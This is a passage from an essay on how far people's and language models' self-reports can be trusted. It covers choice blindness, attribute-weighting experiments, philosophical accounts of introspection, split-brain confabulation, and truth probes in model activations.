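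The participants who noticed nothing explained choices they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, as when somebody who had chosen a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons without realizing it is false. Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap compared the explanations of swapped choices with those of real choices and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotional involvement.

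Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought people cited constantly but did not develop. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory and with things other than faces. When the same group let people taste two jams or smell two teas and then secretly switched the samples, participants noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, extended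 the method to investments and pensions. According to their summary of earlier work, many people miss the manipulation even when researchers account for attention, involvement in the task and social pressure.

Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason they never had, and that neither they nor a listener can tell this from how the reason sounds. Its implications for ordinary explanations are less clear. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which confabulation is normal and true reports are the exception, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because people's failure to recognise false explanations doesn't show how common those explanations are.

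The participants also had little reason to check the picture, because in everyday life the thing we pick up is nearly always the thing we reached for. The experimenter questioned them as if they had chosen the face in front of them, and many may have answered by looking at that face and saying what was attractive about it. A few explanations still fitted the original choice, which suggests that these participants were giving at least part of their real reason. One man, for example, said he had chosen a woman for her smile while holding the picture of a solemn one.

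### Weighing homes and films

Most choices are between goods that differ, with no sleight of hand involved. Someone choosing a flat compares size, price and noise, and some of these matter more to her than others. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can report their attribute weights, meaning how much each feature counts in the choice, and the method they use to turn those weights into a decision.

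The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options. The first two of these studies used imaginary homes to rent. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of them at the end. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as the size of the home, the quality of the kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before answering. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

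Afterwards, they rated how much they had cared about each attribute and in which direction. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts, or heuristics, and said how closely each matched what they had done. The remaining 421 people were observers in the last two studies.

To check the reports, Morris and colleagues had to work out the true weights and methods from the choices. The full method, which economists regard as the rational one, is to multiply each attribute's value by its weight and add up the results:

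value of a home = weight₁ × attribute₁ + weight₂ × attribute₂ + … + weight₉ × attribute₉

The first heuristic uses only one attribute. The second gives equal weight to every attribute that matters. The third considers only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Because some of these can be combined, there are six possible methods in all.

Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.2 and quiet 0.1. Home A scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 on these attributes, and home B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8.

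| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sum | 0.48 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.55 | 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.66 | B |
| Size only | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.2 | B |
| Which is better on each attribute | 0.8 (size) | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 (kitchen and quiet) | A |

Her method can't be identified from one choice, because two of the four methods lead to each answer, but the methods predict different patterns over 100 choices. Morris and colleagues added the noisy-choice rule from inverse planning to allow for mistakes, and calculated which weights and method best explained each person's choices. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it identified the right heuristics more than 80 per cent of the time.

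Only 40 per cent of the participants used the full weighted sum. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, and this probably made people look more ignorant of their own weights than they were.

### What people got right

For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine weights she reported with the nine that best fitted her choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
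|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who used only one attribute could inflate the average correlations, because most people could report a single attribute correctly. If a woman decides entirely by size, her true weights are a one and eight zeros. Her correlation is 1 if she names size and −0.125 if she names another attribute instead. About half of the participants in the home studies chose this way, compared with 15 per cent in the film study. But leaving out all such participants lowers the averages by only about 0.05.

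The high correlations might also have come from people knowing which attributes they had ignored, so the fourth row tests whether they could rank the attributes they cared about most. They did this well for homes but much less accurately for films, perhaps because films with good plots often have good dialogue too, which makes it harder for people to tell which they are responding to.

A correlation measures whether the weights rise and fall together, so someone who exaggerated all her weights equally could still score 1. Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for the two home studies and 0.21 for films.

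People knew less about their methods. Between 35 and 47 per cent were right about all three heuristics, while random guessing among the six methods would have been right one time in six. That is a low standard, because some methods were much more common than others and guessing a common one would have been right more often. Still, people who had used a heuristic were about twice as likely to report it as people who hadn't.

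People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they measured reliably predicted it, including reasoning ability, experience of choosing homes or films, and scores on questionnaires about how well people felt they understood themselves.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of the work and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. The group was right about methods, predicting on average that 36 per cent of people would report their method correctly.

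### What the observers could and couldn't see

A participant might have been accurate without introspection. After choosing the larger home 90 times, she could have noticed the pattern and concluded that she cared about size, as the colleague might after watching her. Or she could have relied on the common knowledge that people like large homes.

To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each of the 421 observers with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw both options in each of that person's 100 choices, learned which one the person had picked, and pressed the same button. She then answered the same questions about the person's weights and method. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers, whereas the people who had made the choices got no bonus for accuracy.

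The observers still did worse than the people who had chosen. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to identify the exact method, although the difference on one measure of method in the film study was too small to rule out chance.

It was harder for choosers to outperform observers in this comparison than in the 1977 one, because Nisbett and Bellows's observers had only a short description to go on. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for a similar test. They knew of studies in which stockbrokers' and clinical psychologists' reported weights partly matched their real ones, but suspected that these professionals were just reciting what they had learned in training. They proposed checking whether a person's reports predicted her weights better than her beliefs about other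 people's weights did. They expected to find little or no awareness, but the new evidence goes against them on this point.

The comparison shows that people have information about their choices beyond the choices themselves and common knowledge, but not that they get it by observing the process of choosing. The woman may remember previous flats or have a theory about herself, such as that she is the kind of person who would hate a small home, and an observer would have neither. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and similar traits. But someone can have an accurate theory about herself that doesn't depend on such experience or traits.

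Nisbett and Wilson had also suggested asking people for their weights before they make any choices. In the 2025 studies, participants gave their weights only afterwards. If a participant's predictions were as accurate as her later reports, she would know what she cares about, but there would be no evidence that she had learned anything from watching herself choose. Nisbett and Wilson could accept this kind of self-knowledge more easily, since they had always allowed that people know their own evaluations and plans. It would be nearly as useful to an interpreter, who needs to know what matters to her but not how she knows it.

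### Why the experiments disagree

Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that hardly anyone would think of as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings. In the home and film studies, every influence the researchers measured was a labelled row in a table, and participants had to read the labels to choose. People may well be good at reporting what they weigh deliberately and bad at noticing what affects them in other ways.

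Both results could be true of the same person. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and the positions of the two options on every trial, and excluded anyone who had chosen the same side more than 80 times in 100. A participant with a slight tendency to choose the right-hand home could have scored a perfect 1 without knowing about that tendency, because the shuffling would have kept it from distorting her fitted weights and nobody asked her about it.

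The number of choices also matters. A shopper who picks one pair of stockings does not need a rule, and is explaining a single event that might have gone differently. Someone making 100 similar choices between homes has good reason to adopt a rule, such as taking the larger one, and can report it because she decided on it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that repeated choices with little at stake may have encouraged simple, easily reported strategies. They answer that people with more complicated strategies were also fairly accurate, and that repetition could equally have made choosing automatic and harder to report.

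The older experiments also measured one factor's effect on a group but asked individuals whether it had affected them. A factor can affect a group on average without affecting everyone in it, so an individual's denial may be true. Fitting a model to each person's choices avoids this problem, but the model may be wrong. For instance, it assumes that the person used the same weights throughout. Such errors usually make people look less accurate than they are, so Morris and colleagues regard their figures as minimum estimates.

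The selection of participants may have made people's reports look more accurate than they usually are. The researchers recruited 900 people for the three choice studies and excluded about a fifth of them, for reasons including inattention, failure to understand the questions and incoherent answers about which attributes they liked. Those who remained were probably better than average at reporting anything. They also chose from tidy tables on a screen. When someone views a real flat, the smell of the stairwell may affect her without appearing on any list, and when she chooses between people, she may not want to know, or to admit, what influenced her.

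Experimenters could combine the two lines of research by changing people's weights without their knowledge and then asking what they care about. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which have altered how people weigh attributes in earlier experiments. Researchers have since adapted this basic design to language models. If people shown such a cue could report how their weights had changed, a shared theory would be an unlikely explanation, since few people have any theory about what such cues do. If they reported their earlier weights, they would be describing what they normally care about, and the cue would have influenced them without their noticing, as the position of the stockings influenced the shoppers.

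## Deciding which self-reports to trust

People reported quite accurately how they weighed homes but missed the effect of a stocking's position entirely, so the colleague can't apply one rule to everything the woman tells him about herself. How far he should trust a report depends on how she arrived at it, and philosophers have given several accounts of how people arrive at such reports.

### Looking inward

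The oldest answer is that she looks inside herself and reports what she finds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) traces this inner-access view from John Locke to David Armstrong, who in 1968 described introspection as the brain scanning itself. In 2003 Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple mechanism for it. Suppose the mind keeps beliefs in one store and desires in another, and the woman has a desire with the content "I eat a bun". A monitor copies that content, puts "I want it to be the case that" in front, and adds the result to her beliefs. If this is right, her report is evidence of her desire much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, because the desire causes the report and would exist without it, and the mechanism can go wrong.

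Alvin Goldman objected that the monitor must also detect whether the state it is copying is a desire or a belief, and how strong that state is. A state is a desire largely because of what it tends to cause, which a simple scanner could hardly detect.

Sydney Shoemaker raised a more basic problem. If self-knowledge came from a detector, the detector could fail completely and leave a person rational but "self-blind", able to learn about her beliefs only by observing her own behavior. She might then see that it is raining, notice that she has left her umbrella behind, and conclude, "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Shoemaker thought that nobody who understood belief could say this. He argued that if she always avoided saying it, nothing would distinguish her from anyone else. One could answer that she avoids it by following a rule to say she believes whatever she is ready to assert.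 But then people could report their beliefs correctly without looking inward.

### Looking at the world

Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that we normally find out what we believe by thinking about the world. Someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about armies and governments, just as she would to decide whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency view because she seems to look through her belief to the world.

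Alex Byrne states the method as a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The woman can apply this rule only after concluding that *p*, and by then she believes it. The rule therefore gives her a true belief about what she believes, even though there are many facts that nobody believes. If she decides that the far café is open and reports that she thinks so, her report is true even if the café is shut.

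Richard Moran adds that she often makes up her mind as she answers. She may have had no opinion about the café until her colleague asked. Because she has committed herself to her answer, it is good evidence of what she believes now and what she will do next. Victoria McGeer compares people in this position to a driver, who knows where the car is going because she is steering it.

The same answer is poor evidence of what she believed earlier. If she has learned since her walk that the café no longer bakes, thinking about the café will lead her to answer that it has no buns, whatever she expected when she set out. The method also works less well for desires, since she can judge that a salad would be better and still want the bun. She can't use it at all to find out why she did something.

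### Interpreting oneself

On a third view, people learn about themselves the same way they learn about others, by observing behaviour. Someone who notices that she keeps driving across town for Thai food can conclude that she likes it. Gilbert Ryle and the psychologist Daryl Bem both emphasised behaviour, though Ryle accepted that we also have twinges and silent soliloquies that nobody else can observe.

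In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) gives such private events a larger role. He accepts that we can introspect what we see, feel and imagine, including the words we say silently to ourselves, but not our beliefs and desires. If "I could do with a bun" runs through the woman's mind, she has to interpret it, just as she would if a friend had said it aloud. Her report is then evidence of what she has concluded about herself. She has more evidence than her colleague, but she uses the same kind of method.

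In an experiment published in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either $1 or $20 to say that a dull task had been enjoyable. Those who got $1 later described the task more favourably than those who got $20. Festinger thought they had changed their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having lied for so little. Daryl Bem thought they had concluded, as an observer would, that someone who praises a task for a dollar probably liked it.

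Alison Gopnik argued that people infer their own mental states much as they infer other people's. She cited studies in which children learn to say that they used to have a false belief at about the same age as they learn to say it of others. If children could observe their own minds directly, we would expect their own beliefs to be easier to report. Nichols and Stich disagreed, citing autistic people who do badly on tests of understanding others but describe their own states in autobiographies, and people with schizophrenia who seem to have more trouble with their own states than with other people's. Researchers still dispute both kinds of evidence. Gopnik's studies concern past beliefs, which children might not recall even if they could observe their present ones directly, and people who write autobiographies have had years to work out what to say.

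### The claw and the shovel

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga worked with patients whose surgeons had treated their epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture flashed to one side of where the patient is looking reaches only the opposite hemisphere. The left hemisphere normally controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

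Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes a test he and Joseph LeDoux had run some twenty years earlier. They showed a chicken claw to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to pick matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left to a shovel, which matched the snow. When asked why he was pointing to the shovel, he answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

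The snow scene had caused the patient's choice, but no information about it had reached the hemisphere that produced his answer. If he had relied on inner access alone, he should have said he didn't know. Self-interpretation explains his answer well, since anyone who had seen the claw and the two pointing hands, but not the snow, might have given the same explanation. A defender of inner access can reply that the surgeons had cut the connection the monitor needed, and that Nichols and Stich had always allowed that people also theorise about themselves. But the defender must then accept that the patient didn't notice he was theorising.

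The case doesn't directly test the transparency view, because he was explaining an action, not saying what he believed. His answer also contained some accurate self-knowledge. He had seen a claw, and he presumably did believe that shovels are useful in chicken sheds. He was wrong only about what had moved his left hand. So the case is evidence against trusting people's explanations of what they do, but much weaker evidence against trusting what they say they see or believe.

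It is also a report of one remark by one patient. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations "the interpreter" and thinks it is always at work in everyone. But Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* notes that the many studies have drawn on only a dozen or so people, all of whose brains had needed drastic surgery. Gazzaniga warns against extrapolating from one person to another. His first three patients could process some language in the right hemisphere, which he later realised was unusual. Another patient, J.W., began to speak about pictures shown to his right hemisphere thirteen years after his operation.

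Gazzaniga supports the wider claim with an experiment by George Wolford, in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80 per cent of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80 per cent of the time, but people look for a pattern and are right only 68 per cent of the time, the same score they would get by guessing "top" on a random 80 per cent of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere uses the better strategy and the left hemisphere uses the worse one. This is evidence that people look for order where there is none, but it doesn't show that they usually invent their reasons, because in an intact brain the information about why someone acted may well be available when she explains herself. The choice-blindness experiments are better evidence that healthy people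 confabulate.

### Mistakes about one's own experience

Even Carruthers exempts current experience from his doubts, but Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, thinks that most of us are bad at describing what we are experiencing now, even when we are calm and take our time.

Schwitzgebel's clearest example is vision. When asked how much of a desk they see sharply at any one moment, most people say a fairly large area. But a person who stares straight ahead and slowly moves a playing card in from the side finds she can't identify it until it is almost in front of her. Precise vision covers only one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. The card test measures what people can detect, which may differ from what they experience, as Schwitzgebel admits. So he also coached people to attend to parts of the scene they weren't looking at. Most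 decided their experience there was much hazier than they had first said. He suspects they were wrong at first because, whenever they wondered whether something looked clear, they looked at it.

Perhaps they were right the first time and Schwitzgebel talked them out of it. He replies that their careful second report was then wrong, so introspection failed either way.

Specialists also disagree about what experience is like. At a seminar in Santa Cruz in 2002, philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond images, inner speech and feelings. Seventeen said that it does and eight disagreed. Schwitzgebel doubts that people with such similar brains and behaviour have such deeply different experiences, though it is possible. He suggests that people remain confident because nobody can show them that they have misdescribed their experience,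 so they never learn to be careful.

These examples show that people can be badly wrong about the general structure of their experience, but not that the woman could easily be wrong about whether her tooth hurts. Schwitzgebel grants that mistakes about a vivid pain, or about a bright colour in the centre of one's view, are hard to imagine. He objects only to treating such cases as typical. In his example, he honestly looks for anger about the dishes and finds none, but his wife sees from his face that he is angry.

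Reports of simple thoughts have also agreed with other evidence when researchers could check them. In 1978 Hamilton and Sanford asked people whether pairs of letters, such as MO or RP, were in alphabetical order, and then how they had worked it out. When people said the answer had come automatically, they had responded quickly, however far apart the letters were. When they said they had run through part of the alphabet, their response times matched the length of the run they reported. These reports answered a narrow question about something that had happened seconds before.

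### What friends see better

People also report their own character, which philosophers generally don't think anyone can introspect. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry. Others would be more accurate on traits that people very much want to have or not to have, because our wishes and fears distort our view of ourselves.

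Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers, and then compared the ratings with how the participants behaved and performed. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the participants took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion, where researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech in a cramped room about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while stern-faced experimenters filmed them.

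The participants were the best judges of their own anxiety, friends were the best judges of intelligence, and everyone did about equally well on talkativeness and dominance. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire adds that people's ratings of their own intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relation to reality. Some people rated themselves too high and others too low. People close to them often gave more flattering ratings but ranked them in roughly the right order.

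Later studies support the idea of an asymmetry but not every detail of it. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises work by Neubauer, Hofer and colleagues, who often found that others judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did. Both self-ratings and others' ratings of numerical intelligence and creativity tended to be at least somewhat accurate, and people usually knew more than others did about their own ability to understand themselves and get on with people. So knowing that people are proud of an ability isn't enough to decide whether to trust their reports of it.

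According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, an earlier study by Kolar and colleagues, from 1996, found that acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison. These included talkativeness, where Vazire found no difference, and even feeling cheated by life, which one would expect a person to know best. Vazire concludes in a project report on her research that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

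### Four questions for the interpreter

The colleague can use these findings to decide how much weight to give a report:

1. What kind of state is she reporting? He has most reason to trust her about a definite sensation or thought, or about what she now believes or intends. He should be more careful with the causes of what she did and with traits that people are proud or ashamed of.
2. How soon after the event is she speaking? A delay gives her time to forget and to fill the gap with something plausible. Some psychologists therefore give people beepers that go off at random during the day, and ask what was in their minds just before the beep.
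3. Does she have a motive to look good? White participants who seem prejudiced on a reaction-time test often deny any prejudice. They may not know about it, or they may know and not want to say, and the gap between the two measures doesn't show which. It may not even show prejudice, since critics doubt that such tests measure attitudes reliably.
4. Would an observer with the same data say the same? If so, she may well be right, but her report gives him little reason to think that she knows more than the observer.

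He can combine the answers using Bayes' rule, by estimating how often someone would give this report if it were true and how often they would give it if it were false. The numbers below are only illustrations.

Suppose the woman says during a meeting that her head hurts, a current sensation that nobody else could have detected. If 90 in 100 people with a headache would say so, and only 3 in 100 people without one would, her report raises the probability that she has one from 10 per cent to 77 per cent. But if the meeting is tedious and a headache would get her out of it, perhaps 15 in 100 people without one would claim to have one. Her report then raises the probability only to 40 per cent, so he has less reason to believe her, even though she is in just as good a position to know whether her head hurts.

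When she says she walked to the far café for a cardamom bun, he should judge her report of what she was thinking separately from her explanation of why she went. If she says that she was thinking about buns as she left the office, and he asks her the same day, he should mostly believe her. An observer would not have guessed cardamom, so that detail probably comes from something she knows about herself. Her answer is weaker evidence about whether the bun or the sunny side of the street made her turn that way. If 80 in 100 people who went for a bun would give it as their reason, but so would 60 in 100 who followed the sun, her answer raises the probability that it was the bun only from 50 to 57 per cent. He would learn more by watching where she goes on cloudy days.

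Finally, suppose that she tells her manager in an appraisal that she writes well. This is a claim about a lasting ability, so asking her sooner would not help. She has an obvious motive to say it, and even if she is sincere, the research on verbal intelligence suggests that people who have read her work may know better. The manager should ask several of them, because their errors partly cancel out. If each reader's rating correlates at 0.3 with how well people really write, and any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.3 with each other, the average of four ratings correlates at 0.3 × √(4 / 1.9), or 0.44, with how well people really write. Part of the advantage that a group of friends has over one self-rating may come from this averaging rather than from special insight. The benefit of averaging disappears if the readers all formed their opinion from the same report, or from what she told them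 about it.

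## Attributing beliefs and desires to language models

With a language model, an interpreter first has to choose which subject to interpret. The colleague at the window did not face this choice because the same woman walked to the café and later explained why, so what she did and what she said counted for or against the same interpretation.

### Network, conversation or character

The subject of these beliefs and desires could be the trained network, which all conversations share. It could be a single conversation, which starts with no memory of the others unless developers have added it. Or it could be the character the text presents. Fine-tuning usually makes this character a helpful assistant, but a user can ask it to play a medieval monk.

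Whether two outputs conflict depends on this choice:

| What the model produces | Network | Conversation | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The earth goes round the sun" as the assistant, and the opposite as the monk, in separate conversations | Conflict, unless one is pretence | No conflict | No conflict |
| As the assistant, a preference for Anna in one conversation and for Ben in another, given the same two job applications | Conflict | No conflict | Conflict |
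| As the assistant, "The museum opens at nine" and then "It opens at ten", in one conversation with no new information | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

If every conversation with a language model is a separate subject, most conflicts among the model's apparent beliefs and desires disappear. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this as a reply to critics who think models are too unstable to have beliefs. On this view, a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next would be two agents, and the chess player would want to win and have no interest in poetry.

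But if we attribute attitudes only to single conversations, knowing about one conversation gives us no reason to expect anything of the next. Suppose researchers show a model the same two job applications, one of them from Anna, in 100 new conversations. If the model favours Anna in 95, attributing a preference for her to the assistant predicts the next conversation well. If it favours her in 52, the assistant has no such preference, though a single conversation might. An interpreter can reasonably attribute an attitude to the most lasting subject whose behaviour the attribution still predicts, and that subject may differ between attitudes.

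### Behaviour or internal states

The interpreter also has to decide what would show that the subject has a belief. An interpretationist tests whether attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour across many settings, while a representationalist looks for the right kind of internal state. Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored list, would pass the interpretationist's test but lack the internal state the representationalist looks for.

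In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs in a model's internal states, partly because the usual behavioural methods work badly on models. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can ask her to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't receive the dollar, and there is no reason to think it would care. They also wrote that models did no long-term planning, which is out of date now that models write and test software over many steps. Their other reason was that researchers can read and alter everything that happens inside a model, which is still true.

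They propose four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
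- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

The accuracy condition is a version of the principle of charity. It is closer to Davidson's version than to Lewis's, which requires only the beliefs that someone with the subject's evidence ought to have. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, since nobody knows which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. The condition applies only to settled questions, just as Davidson's interpreter begins with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than disputed ones like monetary policy.

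The condition of use is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. Researchers then alter the activations so that the model represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false. If it now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", it was relying on that representation. This test is more demanding than asking the model whether a sentence is true, because it checks whether the representation affects a decision about something else.

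### How to train a probe for truth

Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small classifier that sees a model's activations but not the text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train one as follows:

1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at the final full stop, in one chosen layer. By that point, the model has been able to draw on the whole sentence.
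3. They subtract the average of all these activations, leaving a list of numbers *h* for each statement.
4. They search for a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, that makes the following formula give high probabilities for the true statements and low ones for the false:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · *h*))

*w* · *h* means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding up the results. The weights define a "truth direction", and a statement whose activations lie further along it gets a higher probability. Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements left out of its training.

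In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported highly accurate results from similar but nonlinear probes, but the statements they used included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

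To see how this can happen in a simplified case, imagine that a layer has only two numbers for each statement. The first is positive if the statement is true. The second is positive if the city and country belong together, whatever the statement says about them. In an early layer, the second number is much larger. A probe trained on the two sentences without "not" might then learn the weights 0.2 and 1.

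| Statement | Early layer | *w* · *h* | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (0.2, 1) | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−0.2, −1) | −1.04 | 0.26 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (0.2, −1) | −0.96 | 0.28 |
| Paris is not in France | (−0.2, 1) | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The probe gets both negated sentences wrong, because it has mostly learned to detect whether Paris goes with the country. If the sizes of the two numbers were reversed, as they might be in a later layer, the same training would give weights of 1 and 0.2, and the probe would get all four right.

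### What later probes found

*Truth is Universal* (2024) proposed fixing this by including both affirmative and negated statements. True and false statements then separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. One direction separates true from false statements of both kinds, while the other reverses under negation, like the two numbers in the example. The pattern appeared in several model families and for statements in German.

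Poulis and colleagues then examined every layer. In their 32-layer main model, a probe trained on simple statements about cities classified them almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, it labelled almost all the true negated statements false and the false ones true. In the seventh layer, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10 per cent for the general direction. The two were equal at around 33 per cent in the twelfth layer, the layer *Truth is Universal* had studied, and after that the general direction accounted for more. The two-dimensional pattern therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing.

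The method has other limits. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names, and sums with up to three operations. Probes could detect the truth of these statements only in later layers, and probes from different layers agreed less than they did for simple facts. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probe learned. A probe trained in the laboratory may therefore not work on a model's activations during an ordinary conversation.

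A probe may also succeed by picking up patterns in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone. After training on statements about cities, with and without negation, the word-only classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. Probes in two Llama-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99, so they had picked up more than wording. When the training statements said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said that one was smaller, the word-only classifier got every test statement wrong, and the probes scored 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one.

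By 2026, probes could handle simple negation. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B separated true from false statements perfectly, whether or not they contained a negation. In each of 15 further-trained models, the same direction ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one at least 94 per cent of the time. But with a cut-off strict enough to let through only 1 per cent of false statements, just half of the true ones passed in the typical model.

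Of the four conditions, this evidence supports accuracy well and coherence fairly well, at least for simple facts. Uniformity is doubtful. Altering the direction can change whether a model calls a statement true, which is some evidence of use, but tests like the one with the record players are rarer. Researchers also have to train probes on settled facts, and nearly all settled facts are easy to check online and believed by most educated people. A probe that detects what most people believe, rather than what the model believes, would pass many of the same tests, and better training can only reduce this problem. The difference matters most for disputed questions, where we most want to know what a model believes.

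### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein ask more broadly whether a model's internal states represent the world at all. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation, which require, for example, that an internal state carry information, affect behaviour or mirror the structure of what it represents. They conclude that language models satisfy the key conditions of each.

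Their main example is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Because the probes themselves might have computed the board from the moves, the researchers also altered the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model played equally well after openings that they had left out of its training. Later work suggests that it combines its representation of the board with a collection of rules of thumb.

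A model could represent a game board without wanting to win, so Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether models have stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence inconclusive. Some of it comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe them as having goals and beliefs about the code.

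Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set the agents' goals, that each session usually starts afresh, and that instructions and several stages of training pull behaviour in different directions. The first point seems the weakest, because an employee who fixes a fault at her manager's request still wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, since a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour.

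As an alternative to treating each conversation as a separate agent, they suggest that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. But if we decide what would please each user only after seeing the reply, we can make the goal fit any reply, so it predicts nothing, like the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is. To test this explanation, researchers would have to find out beforehand what each user wanted to hear.

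They think representationalists will settle the question more easily, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings and still have much to discover there.

### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this puts too much trust in internal access. They rely on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1992 distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A woman who has to catch a train may accept that the journey to the station takes 40 minutes, though she believes it takes 25. She wouldn't give the higher figure to a friend who asked out of curiosity.

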